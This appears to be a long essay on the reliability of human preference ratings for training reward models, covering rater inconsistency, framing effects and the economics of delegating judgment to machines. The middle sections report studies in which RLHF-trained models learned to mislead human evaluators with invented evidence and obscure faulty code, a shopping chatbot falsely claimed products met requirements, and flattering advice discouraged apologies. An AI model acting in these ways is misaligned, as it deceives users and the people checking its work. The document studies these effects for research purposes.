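| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task fails, for example because the rater misreads it | Fix the task or screen the raters |
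| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Use the answer in training |

Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, whose participants scored chatbot responses on a 100-point sliding scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same message twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a typical case of a constructed preference, a participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

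These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only cases where the scores were far apart. Scores are also a harder test of consistency than comparisons. Someone who gives a friendly greeting 50 points one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and the equivalent request 0. The researchers treat this as a constructed preference, but the person may not have understood the technical language well enough to see that the requests were equivalent.

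In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points lower than the other half, so their inconsistencies don't simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts may not be better, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and the filter may therefore favour strict raters over careful ones. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

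They propose four checks: asking the same question in a later session, rewording it, swapping the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same value. Running all four on a large dataset would be expensive, but even a small set of repeated questions could show which kinds of comparison are unreliable. None of the checks can detect that raters interpret the task differently from one another if each rater is consistent. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, and both could pass every check. Detecting such differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

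### How questions and beliefs change choices

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people choose differently when their payoffs stay the same. Participants learned a delivery game in which they lost 1 point for each move, earned 1 for each coin and earned 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared short stretches of two routes.

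Suppose a vehicle starts 5 moves from its destination and makes three moves. On route A, it collects a coin and ends up 6 moves away. On route B, it heads straight for the destination and ends up 2 moves away. Route A has the higher score so far, −2 against −3. But if the vehicle then drives straight to the destination, it finishes with 42 points on route A and 45 on route B. Which route a rater prefers depends on whether they judge the score so far or the quality of the driving decisions.

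In one experiment that varied only the question, people asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" put more weight on the points so far than people asked "Which path do you prefer?" A question about better decision-making had a smaller effect in the intended direction, but that effect could be due to chance. Training people to judge by either points so far or decision quality had a clear effect in the same game. In a different game, training on points so far still affected people's choices, but training on decision quality did not, perhaps because the calculations had tired them out.

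Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the choices changed because people used the rules to answer different questions. Raters of text could differ similarly if some judge how an answer reads and others judge what would happen if somebody followed it. But these experiments used routes on a grid, and the groups used to test the effects of questions and training had only 9 or 10 people each, so the results don't show how large the effect would be for text.

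Raters' choices also depend on what they believe about the system. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare videos of a self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other slower, safer driving. Before choosing, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

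People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed participants who failed attention checks, and the analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about.

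It was rational for the raters to be influenced by the crashes, because a fast route close to other cars is a good choice only if the driver is skilled. In the economists' terms, the raters' choices combined a payoff with a prediction. Two people who value speed and safety equally will choose differently if they disagree about how well the car drives, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn their predictions along with their values.

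When raters predict outcomes wrongly, the agent they train can perform worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a rater who taught an agent to cross a grid with cliffs. The rater's payoffs stayed the same throughout. When the agent moved exactly as intended, it averaged 7.9 points if the rater knew this and 3.5 if the rater thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.4 if the rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater assumed perfect control.

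### Approval and correctness

If raters can't easily tell whether an answer is right, training on their approval may produce answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Both tasks had known correct answers or extensive tests, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

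Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions did the first task, and ten students with programming experience did the second. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from a model as it was before reinforcement learning or after it, and they earned at least twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one.

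The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The last column covers only questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
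|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't being lazy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence in their arguments, and their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

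The programming result shows the risk of relying on agreement rates. The two easy tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, while actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. By the standard used in most held-out tests, the two easy tests would therefore look like a good substitute for a human judge, and a better one than actual correctness.

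Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a serious flaw in the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens (word fragments), though the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the shortened text. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it. As a result, training could reward little besides a persuasive argument.

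Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Most of this gain came from access to the story, since accuracy stayed close to chance when they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again cut the stories short and withheld them from the reward model.

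This is good evidence that training on ordinary preferences can make answers more correct. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether people would still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were cut short, a milder version of the same flaw.

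The original reading experiments are best understood as an example of what can happen when a reward can't depend on the relevant facts. In those experiments, it couldn't because the researchers made an avoidable mistake. In other tasks, such as advising the bank on a suspicious payment, the facts are missing because nobody has them yet.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

One remedy is to collect ratings after people find out what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that helped people shop. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and a list of three products whose features were hidden. Participants could ask the chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy.

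The researchers trained one chatbot on choices made right after such conversations, and the other on choices made after the rater had learned something about the result, such as whether the product met the requirement. A language model acted as the rater in both cases, but 200 people then tested the finished chatbots. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then keep or return the product.

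The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 scored 0.8.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate choices | Chatbot trained on choices after the outcome |
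|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two immediate ratings is well within what chance could explain, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. But people using the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one training example, that kind of chatbot falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the other kind correctly said that none did. Customers were happy with the false answer until they learned it was false.

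The experiment was unusually favourable to delayed ratings. A product either met the requirement or didn't, and the participants found out within minutes. During training, a language model played the rater and made its choices after seeing simulated outcomes. This works if the simulation is accurate, which is easy to achieve when the computer already has the list of product features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events would need other methods. Because the training raters were simulated, the study doesn't show how strongly real raters' immediate choices would teach a chatbot to mislead.

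### Flattering advice

People may never discover that personal advice served them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about conflicts, with 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants received replies that endorsed what they had done, and others received replies that disapproved of it.

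In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the effect of the endorsing replies compared with the disapproving ones.

| Measure | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
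| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

In all three experiments, people also rated the endorsing replies as about 9 to 15% better. After discussing a real conflict, they trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI system than when they thought a person had written it, but being told this didn't reduce the effect on their judgment.

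These ratings reward advice that makes people less likely to apologize. It is harder to tell whether that is bad for the user. In the imagined disputes, other people had judged the user to be at fault, so feeling more in the right was probably a mistake. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers also measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't check later whether the relationships recovered.

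The comparison also had no neutral reply, because people tended to read attempts at one as approval. Part of the difference in ratings could come from a dislike of being criticized rather than a liking for flattery. Each person rated only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't show how often someone comparing the two side by side would pick the endorsing one.

Even a perfect measure of how things turn out for the user would leave out the other person in the conflict, who may benefit from an apology but doesn't rate the chatbot. A company training on users' ratings would have to measure that person's interests in some other way. Reward models won't fix this, since they choose flattering answers about as often as people do.

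### Do better predictors of preference pick more correct answers?

Reward models that predict preferences better also tend to recognize correct answers better. Three models from the Skywork family, for example, predicted 69.5%, 70.6% and 77.3% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE. Malik and colleagues report that the same models, in the same order, scored 77.4%, 79.9% and 84.6% on the factual questions in RewardBench 2. Three related models are a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense because people often prefer correct answers, and a stronger language model is a better starting point for both tasks.

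However, even a very high correlation across reward models wouldn't show that the preferred answers are correct. Suppose people prefer the correct answer on 80% of pairs and a convincing wrong answer on the other 20%. Three reward models predict people's preferences with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy, and each is equally accurate on both kinds of pair.

| Accuracy at predicting preferences | Correct answers picked, all pairs | Correct answers picked, misleading pairs |
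|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 40% |
| 70% | 62% | 30% |
| 80% | 68% | 20% |

The correlation between the first two columns is exactly 1, although people prefer the wrong answer on one pair in five. It would remain 1 as long as people preferred the correct answer on more than half of the pairs. On the misleading pairs, models that predict preferences better pick the correct answer less often, and a model that predicted preferences perfectly would always pick the wrong one.

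The correlation shows only that the same models tend to do well on both tests. To find out how often people prefer correct answers, researchers have to check their choices against the truth on the same pairs, as Wen and colleagues did with individual answers. A developer who plans to optimize against the score needs to examine the misleading pairs as well as the average, because those pairs show which wrong answers will score highly.

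### Where a quick comparison can replace the outcome

Quick comparisons work best when raters judge output made for them and can experience nearly all of its value while rating it, as with a short poem or picture they asked for. Even then, a rater who finds a picture striking at first may tire of it after a year on the wall.

Pairwise comparisons can also work for factual and practical tasks if the relevant facts are available and raters have the time and skill to check them. A rater can click a link to see whether it works, or look up a quotation in the full story if it is provided. But three minutes may be too short to check a long argument, and ten minutes may be too short to find the rare input that makes a program fail. More time or better tools would help in these cases.

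Spending more time reading a response won't help raters judge it when its value depends on something that happens later or to someone else. A shopper can't tell from a chatbot's confident tone whether a product is suitable, and a person describing a quarrel can't fairly report how the other side will feel. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the average choice more precise but wouldn't supply the missing information, and neither would a reward model that predicted that average perfectly.

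Later outcomes are also an imperfect measure, because they depend partly on luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where buying a ticket is a poor decision even if it wins. Similarly, the bank in the earlier example is right to approve a payment with a 1% chance of fraud, even if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. To judge its fraud team's advice, the bank would need to wait for the results of many similar payments and find out how many customers left after a refusal.

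## Economic theory and labelling practice: when a learned score replaces human judgment

The economists who called judgment uniquely human in a 2018 paper also described there how machines could learn it by observing when people overrule them. Developers of reward models now collect human choices for much the same purpose, and in some recent projects people supply about a tenth of the labels or less. Using machine comparisons instead of human ones saves money when errors are minor and scattered, but can cost far more than it saves when the same error repeats.

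### How an intervention becomes data

In that paper, Agrawal and colleagues treat judgment as noticing something that the machine's prediction leaves out, either a hidden cost that makes the risky action worse than it looks or a hidden opportunity that makes it better. Suppose the bank's fraud detector correctly predicts that a payment is legitimate and recommends approval. An employee blocks it because the customer has asked the bank to stop her gambling payments, and the bank could lose her if it approves this one. After enough such blocks, the detector can learn which payments have this hidden cost, and the employee no longer has to step in.

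Better prediction also changes which interventions people make. Without a prediction, people take the safe action unless they discover an opportunity. Once a good prediction favours the risky action, they change course only if they discover a drawback. If a machine learned from interventions alone, its training data would therefore contain many vetoes and few opportunities that people had spotted. The economists suggest sometimes withholding the prediction to see what people do without it.

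Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem because the rater has to choose every time. But raters can choose only among outputs that somebody has generated, and those may not include what they would have preferred.

### Willing trainers, rare events and privacy

Agrawal and colleagues expected three things to limit this kind of learning. Employees might sabotage the training of a machine meant to replace them. Some events, such as presidential elections, happen too rarely for a machine to learn from them. People might also refuse to share the data needed for a prediction.

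Reward-model developers have had little trouble finding people willing to compare outputs. Contractors are paid to do it, and users of Chatbot Arena and Pick-a-Pic do it while getting answers or pictures they want. Professionals compared work from their own occupations for GDPval, which tests how well models do such work. Carelessness has been a more visible problem than sabotage, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred responses with broken links. But most of these people were outsiders with little to lose. Employees whose own jobs are at stake have a stronger motive to give misleading ratings, and whether they would do so remains largely untested.

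Rare events are easier for a reward model to learn when they resemble common ones. OpenAI's summary model, for example, scored news summaries after training only on Reddit posts. Cases unlike anything in the training comparisons are harder to learn. Anthropic's helpfulness models failed on harmlessness, and more helpfulness comparisons would not have fixed that.

Privacy matters most when a reward model is used to predict personal taste. The model can learn what people generally like from strangers' choices, but predicting how one person differs from the rest requires data about that person, who may not want to share it.

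In the 2026 Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb named two further limits: tastes change, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. A rater can read two recommendations side by side, but a bank can act on only one, so if it refuses a payment, it doesn't see what approving it would have led to. The bank could approve some payments as an experiment, but experiments cost money. In the pricing model of Agrawal and colleagues, the cost is the safe payoff minus the expected payoff of the risky action. With the payoffs from the first section's example, that is 4 − 3 = 1 for each trial.

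The podcast's hosts objected that people can't see the other outcome either. Goldfarb agreed and said that estimating it requires a model of how the world works. He suspected that language models build something like such a model from their training data, but he knew of no rigorous work showing it.

The economists also acknowledged in 2018 that human judgment is biased, although their model treats it as accurate. They left open whether machines would correct the biases or make them worse. Reward models have done both. They average out individual raters' mistakes, but they can also exaggerate a slight preference for longer answers.

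### Why people leave decisions to the machine

A person can keep the right to make a decision and still let the machine make it. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as giving the machine "real authority" while the person keeps formal authority. In Proposition 3, they explain why a person might do this even when that person's judgment would improve the result.

The proposition assumes that a person is responsible for many kinds of decisions, and that monitoring more of them makes the person worse at spotting hidden costs in each. Suppose hidden costs at the bank come to $100 a day on large transfers, $30 on online purchases and $5 on small card payments. The table uses invented catch rates to show how much a manager saves by monitoring one, two or all three.

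| What the manager monitors | Share of hidden costs caught | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|
| Large transfers | 90% | $90 |
| Large transfers and online purchases | 80% | $104 |
| All three | 60% | $81 |

The manager does best to leave small card payments to the machine. She could catch some of its mistakes on them, but the extra work would make her miss more expensive mistakes elsewhere. The economists' model has a similar cut-off. People monitor the decisions where their judgment is most useful and leave the rest to the machine, including some where they would clearly do better.

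If large transfers became three times as common, monitoring them alone would save $270 a day, while monitoring online purchases too would save $264. The manager would then leave online purchases to the machine as well. The economists prove more generally that when decisions that depend heavily on judgment become more common, people may leave more kinds of decision to the machine.

Reinforcement learning divides the work in a similar way, since a reward model scores far more outputs than people could read. But the proposition assumes that people know where their judgment is most valuable, and a developer may not know which outputs the reward model overrates until training has made them common.

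### What a cheap comparison can cost

Suppose a person charges $2 to compare two outputs, a machine does it for almost nothing, and the machine is wrong 5 percentage points more often. If an error costs L dollars, using the machine saves $2 and adds an expected loss of 0.05 × L. The machine is cheaper whenever an error costs less than $2/0.05 = $40.

Held-out tests measure agreement with raters, which can understate the difference between judges' error rates. Suppose each pair has a right answer, the raters who supply the test labels find it 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes. The noisy labels then shrink the gap in accuracy to 0.7 of its true size, so a 5-point gap in agreement means a gap of about 7 points in accuracy, and the break-even falls to $28.

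The error cost below which a machine is cheaper than a human rater is much higher when human judgment is expensive. GDPval's automated grader agreed with an expert about 5 percentage points less often than a second expert did, and each expert comparison took more than an hour. If we assume that an expert comparison costs $100 and treat the 5 points as extra errors, the machine is cheaper when an error costs less than $2,000.

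These calculations assume that every comparison settles a separate decision. The next table covers 10,000 comparisons, which people would charge $20,000 to make. In the last two rows, a company uses all of them to choose between two chatbots, and the wrong choice would cost it $500,000.

| How the company uses the comparisons | Expected extra loss with the machine | Cheaper judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions, $10 per error | $5,000 | Machine |
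| Separate decisions, $100 per error | $50,000 | People |
| One choice of chatbot, scattered errors | Almost nothing | Machine |
| One choice of chatbot, with a 10% chance that a bias reverses it | $50,000 | People |

Scattered errors largely cancel out over 10,000 comparisons, but a bias doesn't. Even so, the company doesn't need people to make all of the comparisons. If raters prefer the better chatbot's answer 60% of the time, 500 human comparisons, which cost $1,000, will identify the better chatbot almost every time, because the standard error is only about 2.2 percentage points. A small human sample can therefore protect against an expensive systematic error, as long as the raters don't share it.

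Training a language model on a reward model's scores is most like the case in the last row, because one bias can affect every answer the trained model gives. The 5-point figure may also become out of date during training, because optimization favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

### How developers divide the labelling

For the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million. People worked only on the first stage, which produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. They checked a small "gold" set under strict rules, where they had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models but made the final decision themselves.

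In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the gold set. They then retrieved unchecked pairs similar to those in the gold set, taking more where the reward model had done worse. They retrieved up to eight for a pair it got wrong, up to four if it had given the right answer a 60% chance, and only one at 90%. Several language models then voted on the label for each new pair, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

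The second stage used no human labelling. The researchers kept a pair's existing label without rechecking it if the reward model was confident enough in that label. People's choices still affected the result because they had shaped the reward models used for filtering. But if the reward model was confident in a wrong label, the error could pass through both stages when the gold set didn't cover it.

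*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a similar division to build a reward model for Chinese. The training data contain 37,618 comparisons by humans and 332,370 by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's choices were sometimes circular, so the researchers trained a reward model on the human comparisons and used it to remove the inconsistencies.

Wen, Lou and colleagues' finished model agreed with human raters on 83.2% of comparisons in a test built from real users' requests and labelled entirely by people. The best of the other models scored 74.8%, although it had scored 93.8% on RewardBench, an English-language benchmark. The researchers conclude that large amounts of AI-generated data don't fully capture human preferences. Part of their model's lead could come from familiarity, because people labelled the test and some of the training data by the same procedure. Still, about one human comparison for every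 nine by GPT-4o was enough to produce a strong model.

A developer could also send people only the pairs with the smallest score gaps, where the machine's choice is least certain. Suppose that in the earlier example the machine makes 2,000 errors on 10,000 pairs and people would make 1,500. Suppose also that half of the machine's errors, and half of people's, fall in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps.

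| Pairs sent to people | Cost | Errors avoided | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,500 with the smallest gaps | $5,000 | 250 | $20 |
| The other 7,500 | $15,000 | 250 | $60 |
| All 10,000 | $20,000 | 500 | $40 |

If an error costs $30, it is worth paying people to judge the pairs with close scores, but not the rest. This works only if those are the pairs where people would help most. People would never see the pairs that the model gets wrong by a wide margin, such as when it gives a fluent falsehood a high score.

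### Keeping preferences out of training

Changing the preferences a model has learned can mean retraining it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that it is usually better to train a model to estimate probabilities and apply preferences afterwards. For example, a bank's fraud detector would estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank would choose the threshold for refusing it.

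The alternative is to build the preferences into training, for example by penalizing missed fraud more heavily. Data and model capacity are limited, and under Gans's assumptions, this kind of training rewards the model less for telling cases apart, so its estimates move closer to the average. Without those limits, both methods could lead to the same decisions.

Suppose a detector trained without preferences sorts payments into two equal groups, with fraud rates of 2% and 14%, while a detector trained with preferences can only sort them into groups with rates of 6% and 10%. The table uses the bank's two thresholds from the first section.

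| Threshold for refusal | Detector trained without preferences | Detector trained with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | Bank refuses the 14% group | Bank approves everything |
| 2.9% | Bank refuses the 14% group | Bank refuses everything |

With the first threshold, approving a payment from the 14% group loses the bank 12.28 on average, while refusing it loses 8.60. The less informative detector therefore costs the bank an average of 3.68 on each of those payments. Moving the threshold can't make the detector distinguish them from other payments.

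Gans notes that this result depends on how developers scale the penalties, and that some weightings could make a model learn more. The result also depends on people being able to use the probabilities. He cites a study in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. If using probabilities takes too much attention, a tool with built-in preferences can lead to better decisions, though a simpler display of the same probabilities might work just as well.

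Gans applies the same idea to RLHF, which builds preferences into the language model. In his account, training multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the drift penalty. If the score is accurate and the developer's aims don't change, this training can't make the average output worse.

The difficulty comes when aims change. Suppose a model gives a direct answer half the time and a cautious one the other half. The direct answer rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and the cautious one rates 0.4 and 0.9. A developer who puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness gives them combined scores of 0.82 and 0.50. With λ = 0.1, training makes the direct answer 96% likely.

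If the developer later puts 80% of the weight on safety, the direct answer scores 0.58 and the cautious one 0.80. The trained model then averages 0.59, and the original model averages 0.69. Generating both answers with the original model and picking the better one under the new weights would give 0.80.

Gans's comparison assumes that picking the best output takes no computing time and that the scores used to pick it are accurate. But generating many candidates does take computing time, and best-of-n can favour outputs whose scores are too high. The developer would also need separate scores for helpfulness and safety, whereas an ordinary reward model learns from overall choices in which raters have already weighed the two against each other. The model's training loss rewards accurate probabilities, as Gans recommends, but those probabilities are for choices that reflect the raters' preferences.

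### What remains for people to judge

The main argument for leaving judgment to humans is that past data may not reveal the payoff at all. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, argues that judgment "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". In his example, an algorithm can learn to predict university applicants' grades, but the university doesn't know how much admitting people with high grades helps it produce successful and ethical graduates. A reward model trained on admissions officers' choices could predict whom they would admit, but it would also copy their guesses about which students serve the university's long-term goals.

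Prat adds that people respond to the algorithm. Applicants already hire consultants to improve their chances, and a new admissions rule would change what they do. The university can't have data on how applicants would respond to a rule nobody has used yet.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation requires someone to fix the judgment in advance, in rules or training data, while a person can adapt to an unusual case. The disadvantage of automation compounds when a task involves noticing one improvement after another. A person with an 80% chance of noticing each next improvement will make 4 on average before stopping. A machine with a 72% chance will make about 2.6, so it would have to gain 56% more from each one to do as well.

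Reward models have a narrower task because they score outputs that already exist. For them, the economists' condition reduces to the break-even calculation, in which automation is worthwhile if its savings exceed the losses from its worse choices. The 2025 paper also concludes that better tools can make full automation less attractive by making people's judgment more productive. The Skywork project partly supports this, because human labels became much more useful when checkers had search engines and language models. But the argument assumes that the automated system stays the same, and advances in AI improve automated judges too.

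The evidence that machines are learning judgment is strongest for familiar choices whose value people can see. For these choices, reward models often predict a new person's choice about as well as another person does, and developers need fewer human labels to build the models. Developers can also update the learned judgment by collecting new comparisons and retraining. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb accepts that people may "move up the stack" as machines learn to predict more of their judgments.

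Goldfarb thinks people will still have to decide how much an error matters. Whether 99.99% accuracy is good enough depends on what happens when the system fails, and people can't settle that by improving its predictions. A company that buys an AI system also delegates part of its judgment to the seller, so he advises deciding which outcomes matter before talking to one. He mentions the head of AI at a large healthcare organization, who used to build tools and now hears more than 20 proposals a week and picks one or two. To choose, he has to know which decisions his colleagues would hand over and who would resist. Goldfarb thinks an AI could in principle make such choices, but not for a long time.

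Delegation also concentrates judgment, because a developer that builds its values into a widely used model applies them to a very large number of decisions. Goldfarb says this could give a few companies extraordinary power.

The last limit he sees is that machines meant to serve people have to learn what people want. The payoffs would therefore still come from people, even if machines evaluated nearly every individual outcome.
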